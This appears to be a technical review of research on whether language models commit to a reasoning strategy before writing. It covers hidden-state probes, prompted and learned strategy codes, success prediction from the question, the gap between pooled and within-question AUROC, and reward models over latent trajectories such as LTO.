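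Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models use the information that researchers can find in them. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read hidden states, to predict the coming rhyme word from the line break. The probes worked better in the larger models of all three families tested. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. A verifier could still use a signal like the one in these two models, since the signal only has to correlate with the rhyme, but setting the hidden state would not have controlled which rhyme they wrote.

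*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' planning horizon as myopic, based on probes of written chains of thought on 12 tasks. One task asks whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. In a model trained on these tasks, the probe's probability for the right answer was 51% after the model had counted all but the last digit, and 97% after it had counted the last one. The first hidden states of a chain also predicted its length poorly, except on tasks where the length followed from the size of the input.

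Their probes looked for the answer, though, and a model can commit to a method before it settles on an answer. A pre-decoding verifier needs that early commitment. In the counting task the method hardly varies, which is probably why the probes could predict tokens further ahead there than on knowledge questions. None of these studies finds early commitment to a method on problems where several methods could work, so for now anyone who wants z before the text has to supply it.

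### A strategy named in a prompt

The simplest way is to tell the model what to do. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, tried this with four strategies on logic puzzles. In one puzzle, each of three characters either always lies or always tells the truth:

- A says that if C is truthful, B is a liar.
- B says that A is truthful exactly when C is a liar.
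- C says that A is truthful.

A solver who uses "supposition following" might suppose that A lies. Then C's statement is false, so C lies too. But A's statement applies only if C is truthful, so it is true, which contradicts the supposition. A must therefore be truthful, which makes C truthful and B a liar. A solver who uses "chain construction" instead derives implications from the statements and links them until they reach the conclusion.

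Zhang and colleagues read 100 responses per prompt to see whether the models obeyed. The percentages that followed each strategy, with and without the instruction, were:

| Strategy | Phi-4, instructed | Phi-4, no instruction | R1-Distill, instructed | R1-Distill, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99 | 88 | 81 | 64 |
| Chain construction | 61 | 12 | 53 | 11 |
| Compound (combines several relations repeatedly) | 81 | 12 | 78 | 34 |
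| Concatenation (merges statements into one) | 55 | 17 | 32 | 2 |

The instruction strongly affects how often the model uses each method, but doesn't determine which one it uses. If z is the prompt, V(x,z) is the chance of success under that instruction, whichever method the model then uses. V(x,z) is therefore the right number for choosing a prompt, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know whether chain construction suits a puzzle.

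On average, the choice of strategy hardly mattered. Phi-4 solved between 45.1% and 49.0% of these puzzles under the four prompts and 47.2% with no strategy named. A verifier would help only to the extent that the best strategy differs from puzzle to puzzle. The study reports a much higher ceiling for a perfect choice, which suggests but does not prove that it does. Zhang and colleagues had the model write all four solutions, then chose among them by voting, token probabilities or a verifier that read the text. They did not try to predict the best strategy in advance, so although each strategy was fixed before decoding, its score was available only afterwards.

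### A code learned from the model's own solutions

A prompt works only for strategies that somebody can name. Altabaa and Lafferty tried to learn z from a model's solutions without names or labels. To check the result, they built six families of problems that have several known solution procedures.

| Task | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sorting five numbers | bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
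| Finding a path on a grid | right first; down first; alternating |
| Solving ax + b = c | subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
| Converting to another base | repeated division; via binary; decomposition |
| Adding three-digit numbers | carrying from the right; partial sums from the left; rounding |

To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, the left-to-right solution is 3 + 7 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20. The pairwise solution is 3 + 7 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 10 + 10 = 20. Both begin with the same step, so a reader can't tell them apart until the second. A working z would distinguish them from the start.

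Altabaa and Lafferty trained a base model on solutions that followed randomly drawn procedures, then froze it. Linear probes could recover the procedure from the model's hidden states, especially at positions in steps specific to that procedure. The model therefore represented strategies, but this result did not provide a way to choose among them.

The system uses copies of the base model adapted with a small number of extra parameters. The router takes the question and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z. Because z is a vector here, an integral replaces the sum in the factorisation. The system samples a z and inserts it as an artificial token that the generator can use at every step. During training only, another network, q, infers z from the question and a finished solution.

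The standard way to train such a system minimises

E_q[−log g(y|x,z)] + KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ r(z|x))

The left term falls when z helps to predict the solution. The right term measures how far q's distribution over z differs from the router's, and it rises when q contains information about z that the router cannot get from the question. With three equally likely procedures, a z that identifies the procedure perfectly lowers the left term by log 3, or 1.10, and raises the right term by the same amount, so a generator that ignores z does just as well. The generator also starts as a copy of a model that has no z, so nothing pushes it to begin using one. In the experiments, solutions stayed valid under standard training, but z was almost unrelated to the procedure.

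The method that worked gives extra weight to the tokens that the base model finds surprising. The surprisal of token t is

b_t = −log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it. In the pairwise solution above, the opening "3" rules out working from the right. It has probability 2/3, so its surprisal is 0.41. The "2" that opens the second step rules out left to right, with probability 1/2 and surprisal 0.69. Everything else follows almost with certainty. If weights are proportional to surprisal, these two tokens get 37% and 63% of the total, whereas equal weights over twenty tokens would give them 5% each. The loss also measures the remaining prediction error as a fraction of the base model's own, and a factor β reduces the charge for information in z.

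Reducing β did not make the standard objective work in many runs on randomly initialised models. Giving most weight to the predictable tokens made z match the procedures less closely, which supports the idea that strategies appear where the base model's predictions are uncertain.

In the most important test, Altabaa and Lafferty drew a z for one question, reused it on another from the same family, and checked whether both solutions followed the same procedure. If the three procedures stayed equally common, a z with no effect would produce a match about a third of the time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, procedures transferred between questions under the new objective but not under the standard one.

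A model that had dropped all but one procedure would also pass this test, and it would pass the study's fidelity test, which checks only that solutions remain valid. But the z values inferred for different procedures within each family moved apart during training, which is evidence against that explanation. The same region of z could still mean different things for sorting and addition, so a verifier would have to learn what z means for each kind of problem.

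Altabaa and Lafferty did not train a verifier over z, and their benchmark could not have tested one properly. Every procedure in the benchmark leads to the correct answer, so V(x,z) differs between procedures only if the model makes more mistakes in one than in another. They mention directed search over strategies as a future use and leave open whether the method extends beyond synthetic tasks.

### A latent planning state

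A latent reasoning model computes vectors before it produces text, so those vectors might serve as z without further training. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest candidate, PLaT, which has two parts. A Planner turns the question into a sequence of vectors, each computed from the question and the vectors before it. A Decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. It does not take the question or the earlier text as input, and its output is not fed back to the Planner.

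The Planner is deterministic, so each question has exactly one plan, with probability 1 under r(z|x). All the variety comes from sampling in the Decoder. Wang and colleagues sampled ten texts per position and got an average of 4.6 different ones, and a language model rated 4.3 of those valid. They counted texts as different if the wording differed at all, and caution that the texts do not amount to different solution strategies.

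With a model of about a billion parameters, PLaT solved 36.2% of GSM8K problems in one try and 80.6% in at least one of 128 tries. CODI, a latent reasoning model trained to imitate written reasoning, rose from 54.6% to 72.4%, and a model that wrote out its reasoning rose from 50.0% to 93.2%. PLaT's gain of 44 points arises entirely after the plan is complete, so V(x,z) is just the model's average success rate on the question, and a verifier that scored the whole plan would give all 128 candidates the same score.

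| Candidate for z | Can differ between attempts before any text exists | Evidence that it controls the method |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy named in a prompt | yes | models followed it in 32% to 99% of responses |
| Learned code | yes | it carries a procedure to related problems, on synthetic tasks |
| PLaT's planning states | no | none, since one plan yields many texts |

### When the answer changes but the method does not

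The work on LatentRM used noise to make Coconut, a latent reasoning model, produce varied candidates. Suppose a little noise changes the answer from 10 to −10 while the model still solves the same equation in the same way. If z stands for the method, both candidates have the same z and the same V, so a verifier of strategies should score them equally even though one is wrong.

If z is the vector itself, the candidates have different z and a verifier can separate them, but z is no longer a strategy. When a vector determines the whole text, V(x,z) can only be 0 or 1, and estimating it means judging whether that particular answer is right. Reward models over latent trajectories score vectors of this kind, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the method is good.

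Wang and colleagues give an example in which even the vector is too coarse to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one. At the state where one answer began, PLaT's most likely output was −10, but a sampled output was 10, the correct answer. Both outputs came from the same vector, so only a verifier that scored the text after decoding could have ranked the correct one higher.

Altabaa and Lafferty's transfer test is a practical way to distinguish strategy from execution. A change to the vector is a change of strategy if it changes the procedure on the original question and on others, and a change in execution if it only alters a sign in one solution.

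### When the method changes halfway

Some solutions combine methods. A model may start by multiplying out the powers of 7, then switch to using the cycle in their last digits once it appears. Mixtures like this are common. When Zhang and colleagues didn't specify a strategy and counted every one that Phi-4 used, they got 129 labels from 100 responses.

The factorisation can cover such cases if z describes the whole policy, for example "multiply until a pattern appears, then use it". V then includes the chance that the model notices the pattern. The 10% success rate for multiplying out could arise this way if the model notices the cycle in 6% of attempts, succeeding in 90% of those and 5% of the rest. V would then be 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.05, or about 10%.

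That forecast is right at the start but far too low once the model finds the cycle and the chance of success jumps to 90%. A score fixed before decoding misses this change, which a verifier that reads the text can detect. The alternative is to let z change during decoding and rescore it after each change, but every score after the first then depends on text the model has already written.

Neither learned system shows how well this would work. Altabaa and Lafferty insert z once, and each solution in their benchmark follows one procedure throughout. PLaT computes a new vector for each stretch of text, but the Planner never receives the text, so it cannot change strategy in response to a pattern in it.

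## Predicting success from the question alone

Before a model writes anything, its hidden states can help predict whether it will answer a question correctly. These predictions can help decide which model should answer and how many attempts to make, but they can't rank attempts at the same question.

### How a linear probe works

In an ordinary language model, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The state at the last token of the prompt is therefore the first that can reflect the whole question. To train a probe, researchers save this state for thousands of questions, let the model answer them, and label each state by whether the answer was right. A linear probe then computes

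s = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression is the usual way to choose w and b, and it also converts s into a probability.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. Its w is the average state for questions the model got right minus the average for questions it got wrong, and the score is how far a new state lies along w from the midpoint of the two averages. For example, if states had only two coordinates and the averages were (2, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones, the midpoint would be (1, 1) and w would point along the first coordinate. A state of (1.5, 3) would then score +0.5, which leans towards success, and its second coordinate would not affect the score.

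A linear probe is too simple to solve the problem, so if it predicts well, the state must already contain the information in an accessible form. That information may be trivial, though. Long questions tend to be harder, for instance, so the probe might only be detecting length. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a classifier that gets only the question's text.

### How much the hidden state adds to the text

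Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, made this comparison on three sets of mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered all three with written reasoning, which gave six datasets. Half the answers in each dataset were right, so guessing would score 50%. The probe was a small neural network instead of a linear probe, and the baseline was BERT, an older language model that they trained to classify the text. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that the probe and BERT each predicted correctly.

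| Model and problems | BERT, before writing | Probe, before writing | Probe, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 (school exercises) | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

Before the model began writing, the probe beat BERT on all six datasets, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. But on five of them, BERT alone achieved most of the probe's improvement over guessing. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe's accuracy stayed between 73.8% and 76.5% from the first token to the last. The written reasoning didn't help this probe, as one would expect if the probe mostly recognises hard problems.

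Accuracy on balanced data can also mislead. Llama solved 22% of the problems in the original Olympiad set, so always predicting failure would be right 78% of the time on that set. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the share of correct answers.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report that linear probes had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85 averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, depending on the model and how it produced its answer. The probes beat a classifier based on word frequencies in all nine settings. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, they predicted whether at least one of five programs would work, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.91. The word-frequency classifier reached 0.86 on the same benchmark, so the wording of the task contains much of this signal.

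That weakens a similar result in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026). A probe on Qwen3-4B predicted first-attempt success on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks with an AUROC of 0.881, and still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. This rules out length as the main explanation, but comparing the probe with a classifier based on the prompt's words would have been a harder test.

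### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested how well hidden states represent a problem's difficulty for people and for the model itself. They used problems from the AMC, an American school competition, with difficulty ratings estimated from students' results. Probes predicted the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Even so, a probe trained on the model's outcomes predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

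The study concludes that success becomes harder to predict when a model reasons for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, and its average AUROC in mathematics fell from 0.78 at the lowest to 0.64 at the highest, while accuracy rose. Much of that fall comes from the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The model got 28 right at the highest setting, so the AUROC of 0.375 there depends on where the probe ranked the two it got wrong. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was about 0.85 at every setting. The decline is more convincing on the AMC, where the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 across nearly 3,000 problems.

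### Where a probe stops working

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another. They trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used two baselines, the model's own stated confidence and a classifier trained on numerical representations of the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

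| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

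On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. But on the four middle sets, the probe beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is the best evidence that hidden states contain information about the model's knowledge that the text does not, because a classifier that had only learned which topics are hard in TriviaQA would lose its advantage on other datasets.

The probe trained on trivia was close to guessing on GSM8K, perhaps because recalling a fact and carrying out several steps of arithmetic can fail for different reasons. The hidden states do contain a usable signal on GSM8K, since probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on it scored between 0.63 and 0.77.

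Transfer can fail within mathematics too. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, training on GSM8K instead of MATH lowered the AUROC on MATH from 0.85 to 0.54. Yet *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe that reads hidden states during reasoning transferred well in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench. None of these studies tested whether a probe trained on mathematics transfers to code.

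Changing the sampling policy changes what the probe has to predict. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A probe trained on single attempts might still rank the questions correctly under the new policy, but its probabilities would be far too low. Majority voting can also change the ranking. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the correct answer will usually lose the vote when all the wrong answers agree, while a correct answer that appears only 30% of the time can win if the wrong ones are scattered. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each policy, so their results show that success is predictable under several policies, but they don't show that one probe works for all of them.

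### Routing, abstaining and spending samples

Despite these limits, a prediction made before writing can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two smaller models, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. For each question, their router chose the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take λ = 0.1, a cheap model with c = 0.1 and an expensive one with c = 1. If the predictions are 0.95 and 0.97, the values are 0.94 and 0.87, so the cheap model answers. On a harder question with predictions of 0.30 and 0.80, the values are 0.29 and 0.70, and the expensive model answers.

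On MATH, the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort reached 92.0% for $40.00, so the router cost about 70% less. But using medium effort on every problem gives 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving comes from avoiding high effort, and that doesn't require a probe. A router with perfect knowledge would have reached 95.7% for about $6.40, so better predictions could substantially raise accuracy and lower cost.

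A system can use the same kind of score to decide when to abstain. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally replied "I don't know", and probe scores were especially low on those questions. A system could pass low-scoring questions to a person instead of answering them.

Predicted success can also be used to set the number of attempts for each question. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) predicts how much each question would gain from more samples and divides a fixed budget accordingly. Suppose one question has a success rate of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the budget is 20 attempts. If each question gets 10, the average coverage, or chance that at least one attempt is correct, is 82.6%. If the easy question gets 2 and the hard one gets 18, it rises to 92.0%. A separate method is still needed to identify a correct attempt among the 18.

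*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for coding agents to use the same token budget. Using difficulty to choose which tasks to spend attempts on solved more tasks than stopping unpromising runs early.

### Why the score cannot choose between attempts

All these decisions compare questions or models. None involves choosing among one model's attempts at one question, which all get the same score.

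Consider again a set of questions in which half have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and let the score equal the question's success rate. No question-only predictor could do better. Over the whole set, 90% of correct attempts come from easy questions, and 90% of incorrect attempts come from hard ones. If the set is large, drawing one correct and one incorrect attempt at random gives four cases:

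| | Incorrect attempt is at a hard question | Incorrect attempt is at an easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt is at an easy question | 81%: correct attempt scores higher | 9%: tie |
| Correct attempt is at a hard question | 9%: tie | 1%: correct attempt scores lower |

Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC (the AUROC over all attempts at all questions) is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The within-question AUROC is 0.5, as in the earlier example with two questions.

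When all ten attempts at a question get the same score, best-of-N does no better than a single attempt. It succeeds 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, or 50% on average. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, is 82.6%, so a verifier that could recognise correct attempts would add more than 32 points.

A formula from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why the pooled figure hides this failure:

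AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. In a set of 1,000 such questions with ten attempts each, only about 8,000 of the roughly 25 million pairs come from the same question, so λ is about 0.03%. If a second verifier kept the same ranking between questions but also broke every tie within a question correctly, best-of-ten accuracy would rise from 50% to 82.6%, but the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0002.

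When each question has only one attempt, as in Di Cicco's study, λ is zero, so even a high pooled AUROC gives no information about ranking attempts at the same question.

### The gap in real data

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions using only the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem. This score uses neither the solution itself nor the wording of the question, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873, which is within the range reported for hidden-state probes.

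*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported that a probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Bulut then closely reconstructed this result on 128 MATH problems, with an AUROC of 0.849. To test whether the probe could rank solutions to the same problem, Bulut used 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough variation in outcomes. The AUROC was 0.496, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe had mostly picked up which problems were hard.

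*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with probes that read hidden states about 15% of the way through a solution. The drop also appears in scores computed without a probe, such as the token-level certainty measure in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026).

| Source | Score | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
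| Bulut | probe after four tokens, MATH | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| He and colleagues | probe 15% of the way through, logical deduction, average of four models | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* | certainty about the tokens written | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | failure rate of the model on the task, coding agents | 0.945 | 0.500 |

These results don't rule out useful early signals. In a follow-up, Bulut found that failures on three of the 22 problems were recognisable from the first few tokens. On two of those, the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. But the average signal was small, and the pooled AUROC would have been high even without it.

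### What a claim of strategy scoring has to report

Now suppose that 0.9 and 0.1 are the success rates of two strategies for the same question, such as looking for a cycle in the last digits of powers of 7 and multiplying the powers out. Half the candidates follow each strategy, and the score equals the strategy's success rate. The AUROC is again 0.90, by the same arithmetic, but it is now a within-question AUROC. Ten candidates will almost always include one that uses the cycle, so best-of-ten raises accuracy from 50% to about 90%.

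Showing that a verifier scores strategies therefore requires the within-question AUROC, computed from several attempts at each question. It also requires best-of-N accuracy, reported next to the accuracy of a random choice and the coverage of the same candidates. If the score is fixed before decoding, rollouts under each strategy are also needed to show the accuracy a perfect score could reach, which is 90% here.

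The attempts should all come from the same model. Otherwise, a within-question AUROC above 0.5 can come from differences in model strength. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compared runs by different coding models on the same software issue. Model identity alone gave a within-issue AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that used the run itself scored 0.60 to 0.61.

If looking for a pattern works better than brute calculation on most questions, a verifier that always scores it higher will rank candidate strategies fairly well without using the question. A fixed instruction to look for patterns would then do as well as the verifier. To rule this out, the comparison needs a baseline that scores each strategy by its average success rate on other questions. A verifier that beats this baseline has learned something about which strategy suits which question.

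Only questions with both correct and incorrect attempts contribute to a within-question AUROC, and a benchmark of thousands of questions may contain few of them. How the questions are weighted can also affect the result. Bulut's 0.496 gives more weight to problems with more failures, while counting every correct-incorrect pair equally gives 0.515. Both are consistent with guessing, but a small claimed advantage could depend on the weighting.

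## Reward models for latent trajectories

A latent reasoning model can follow different latent trajectories on the same question, so a verifier that reads the trajectories can rank attempts at that question, which a question-only probe cannot do. To do this, Du and colleagues score the passes of Huginn's loop in a method called Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), and You and colleagues score Coconut's continuous thoughts with LatentRM. Both groups call their verifier a reward model.

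### Training a classifier on Huginn's loop

To collect training data, Du and colleagues run Huginn five times on each training problem, each time from new random noise. For MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks with only 374 training problems, they run it 50 times on each. They label each trajectory 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and they don't label single passes.

With the default 32 passes, Huginn produces 32 vectors for every output token. The classifier averages these vectors over the tokens, which leaves one vector per pass. A two-layer transformer processes the 32 averaged vectors in order, and a small network turns the average of its outputs into r, the estimated probability that the answer is right. Training minimises binary cross-entropy on each trajectory separately.

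Du and colleagues found signs that this could work. When they plotted many trajectories for a single problem, those that led to right answers ended close together, while those that led to wrong answers scattered. They also compared four statistics of the vectors, such as entropy, which differed little between right and wrong trajectories in the first passes and more in later ones. The plots are better evidence because the statistics pool all the problems in a dataset, so they may partly reflect the difference between easy and hard problems.

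### From scores to a choice

The obvious next step is best-of-N with r as the score. Du and colleagues argue that this exploits the classifier's mistakes, since the top score may belong to a wrong trajectory that the classifier overrates. They instead look for a distribution π over trajectories that maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model's own distribution over trajectories, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from it. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that departure. The solution gives trajectory i a probability proportional to π₀(i) exp(r_i/β).

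Computing π₀(i) is hard, but trajectories sampled from the model already turn up in proportion to it. LTO therefore works as follows:

1. Sample N trajectories (20 in the main experiments), score them all, and note the highest score, r_max.
2. Pick one of the N at random.
3. Accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose three trajectories score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and β is 0.2.

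| Score | Acceptance probability | Chance of being the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | exp(0) = 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | exp(−1) = 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | exp(−2.5) = 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last column is each acceptance probability divided by their sum, 1.45. Once all the scores are known, a program could sample from that column directly and skip the repeated attempts.

Du and colleagues tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, which bring the rule closer to best-of-N. In this example, the rule selects the top trajectory 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at 0.01. It selects the top trajectory less often when there are more lower-scoring ones. If one trajectory scores 0.9 and nineteen score 0.7, it selects the top one only 28% of the time at β = 0.1, because the other nineteen have more combined weight. This helps if the lone high score is a mistake, but if the score is right, the rule usually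 passes over the best trajectory.

The experiments are much better evidence for LTO than its theorem is. Under the theorem, if every score is within ε of the truth (1 for a right trajectory, 0 for a wrong one), accuracy differs from what a perfect classifier would give by at most √(4ε/β). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that allows a gap of 63 percentage points. The bound is informative only when ε is below β/4, because otherwise it is at least 1. Du and colleagues infer from the classifier's high AUROC that ε is small, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when ε, the largest error on any candidate, is large.

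Despite its name, LTO does not change the model or any trajectory. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if all 20 answers are wrong, LTO returns a wrong answer.

### Accuracy on Huginn and on ordinary models

The table shows Huginn's accuracy in percent with 20 candidates per problem. GSM-Symbolic consists of template-generated variants of GSM8K problems, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

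| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 32.6 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Majority voting | 33.3 | 26.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Highest model confidence | 34.2 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 28.8 |
| Voting weighted by the classifier | 37.5 | 30.1 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| LTO | 38.5 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 29.9 |

LTO scores highest on all five datasets, but it beats a single attempt by more than about two points only on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Most of the gain comes from the classifier rather than the sampling rule, since a vote weighted by the same scores gets within a point of LTO on every dataset. Asking Huginn to judge its answers in words lowered GSM8K accuracy to 26.2%.

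The classifier also transfers to datasets it was not trained on. GSM-Symbolic has no training problems, so its column already shows results for a classifier trained on GSM8K. Du and colleagues tried every pairing of training and test sets. A classifier trained on CommonsenseQA still improved accuracy on all three mathematics sets, and one trained on all the data did about as well as the specialised ones. By contrast, the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which read only the question, fell to near chance when trained on trivia and tested on GSM8K. The classifier may transfer better because a loop that fails to settle looks much the same whatever the problem is about. That would fit the scattered trajectories in the plots, but nobody has tested it.

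Du and colleagues also applied LTO to ordinary language models by treating each layer as a pass, so the hidden states of layer 1 become the first step, those of layer 2 the second, and so on. These models have no starting noise, so each of the 20 attempts gets a different worked example in its prompt.

| Model and dataset | One attempt | Majority voting | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, GSM8K | 12.4 | 20.9 | 25.2 |
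| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 30.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, SVAMP | 52.1 | 61.2 | 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, MATH | 55.2 | 55.5 | 61.9 |

Many of these gains are far larger than Huginn's. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 103%, comes from the first row, where the model initially solves only one problem in eight. Changing the worked example probably varies the candidates more than changing the noise does, so there is more to choose from. Some of the gain may also come from avoiding attempts whose worked example was unhelpful.

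### Why an AUROC near 1 adds two points

LTO improves accuracy less on SVAMP than on GSM8K, even though the classifier ranks trajectories better on SVAMP. It adds 2.1 points to a single attempt on SVAMP, where the classifier's AUROC is 0.987, and 5.9 points on GSM8K, where the AUROC is 0.884.

LTO's gain on SVAMP is small mostly because Huginn's attempts at a problem rarely differ in correctness. Only 60 of the 1,000 test problems got both right and wrong answers, and 486 got only right ones. A single attempt solves about 517 problems, including roughly 31 of the 60 mixed ones. LTO solves about 538, including 52 of the 60. The classifier therefore raises the success rate on mixed problems from about 52% to about 87%. These are estimates because they combine figures from separate runs, but they suggest that the classifier does rank candidates within a question. The sampling rule can't explain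 much of the small gain either, since a perfect choice would have solved only eight more problems.

The AUROC of 0.987 is not evidence of that ability, because it is pooled over all the problems. On data with this split, a score equal to each problem's success rate would reach about 0.998, even though it would be the same for every trajectory on a given problem. Du and colleagues report no within-question AUROC, so the 52 problems out of 60 are the best available substitute.

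An experiment with shorter loops supports this explanation. Du and colleagues trained new classifiers for 16 and 24 passes and repeated the test on SVAMP:

| Passes | Mixed problems | One attempt | LTO | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 50.3 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| 24 | 86 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| 32 | 60 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 54.6 |

A longer loop makes each attempt slightly better but also makes the attempts more alike. With a good verifier, the lost variety outweighs the gain per attempt, so 16 passes do better than 32. The difference is even larger on GSM8K, where LTO reaches 43.4% with 16 passes and 37.8% with 32. When an answer will be chosen from several candidates, it therefore makes sense to tune the model for that purpose, since the best setting for a single attempt may be the wrong one.

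### How early the Huginn classifier can score

The classifier averages over all the output tokens, so it can't finish its score until the whole text has been generated. Du and colleagues compared the AUROCs of three versions of this average, which shows how much the later tokens contribute.

| Tokens averaged | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 0.742 | 0.980 | 0.595 | 0.742 |
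| Last ten | 0.863 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 0.773 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.671 | 0.807 |

On GSM8K, much of the signal comes from late in the answer. Even the ten-token version requires decoding nine tokens first. A true pre-decoding score would use only the loop that produces the first token, a case the comparison doesn't include. The SVAMP figure of 0.980 looks promising, but it is also pooled.

Du and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the first t passes for each token, for every t from 1 to 32, and found that performance improved with t and then levelled off. This experiment does not test early prediction, because it limits the number of passes per token and not the number of tokens. The first pass for the hundredth token takes the preceding 99 tokens as input, so a classifier restricted to first passes can still use information from almost the whole written answer.

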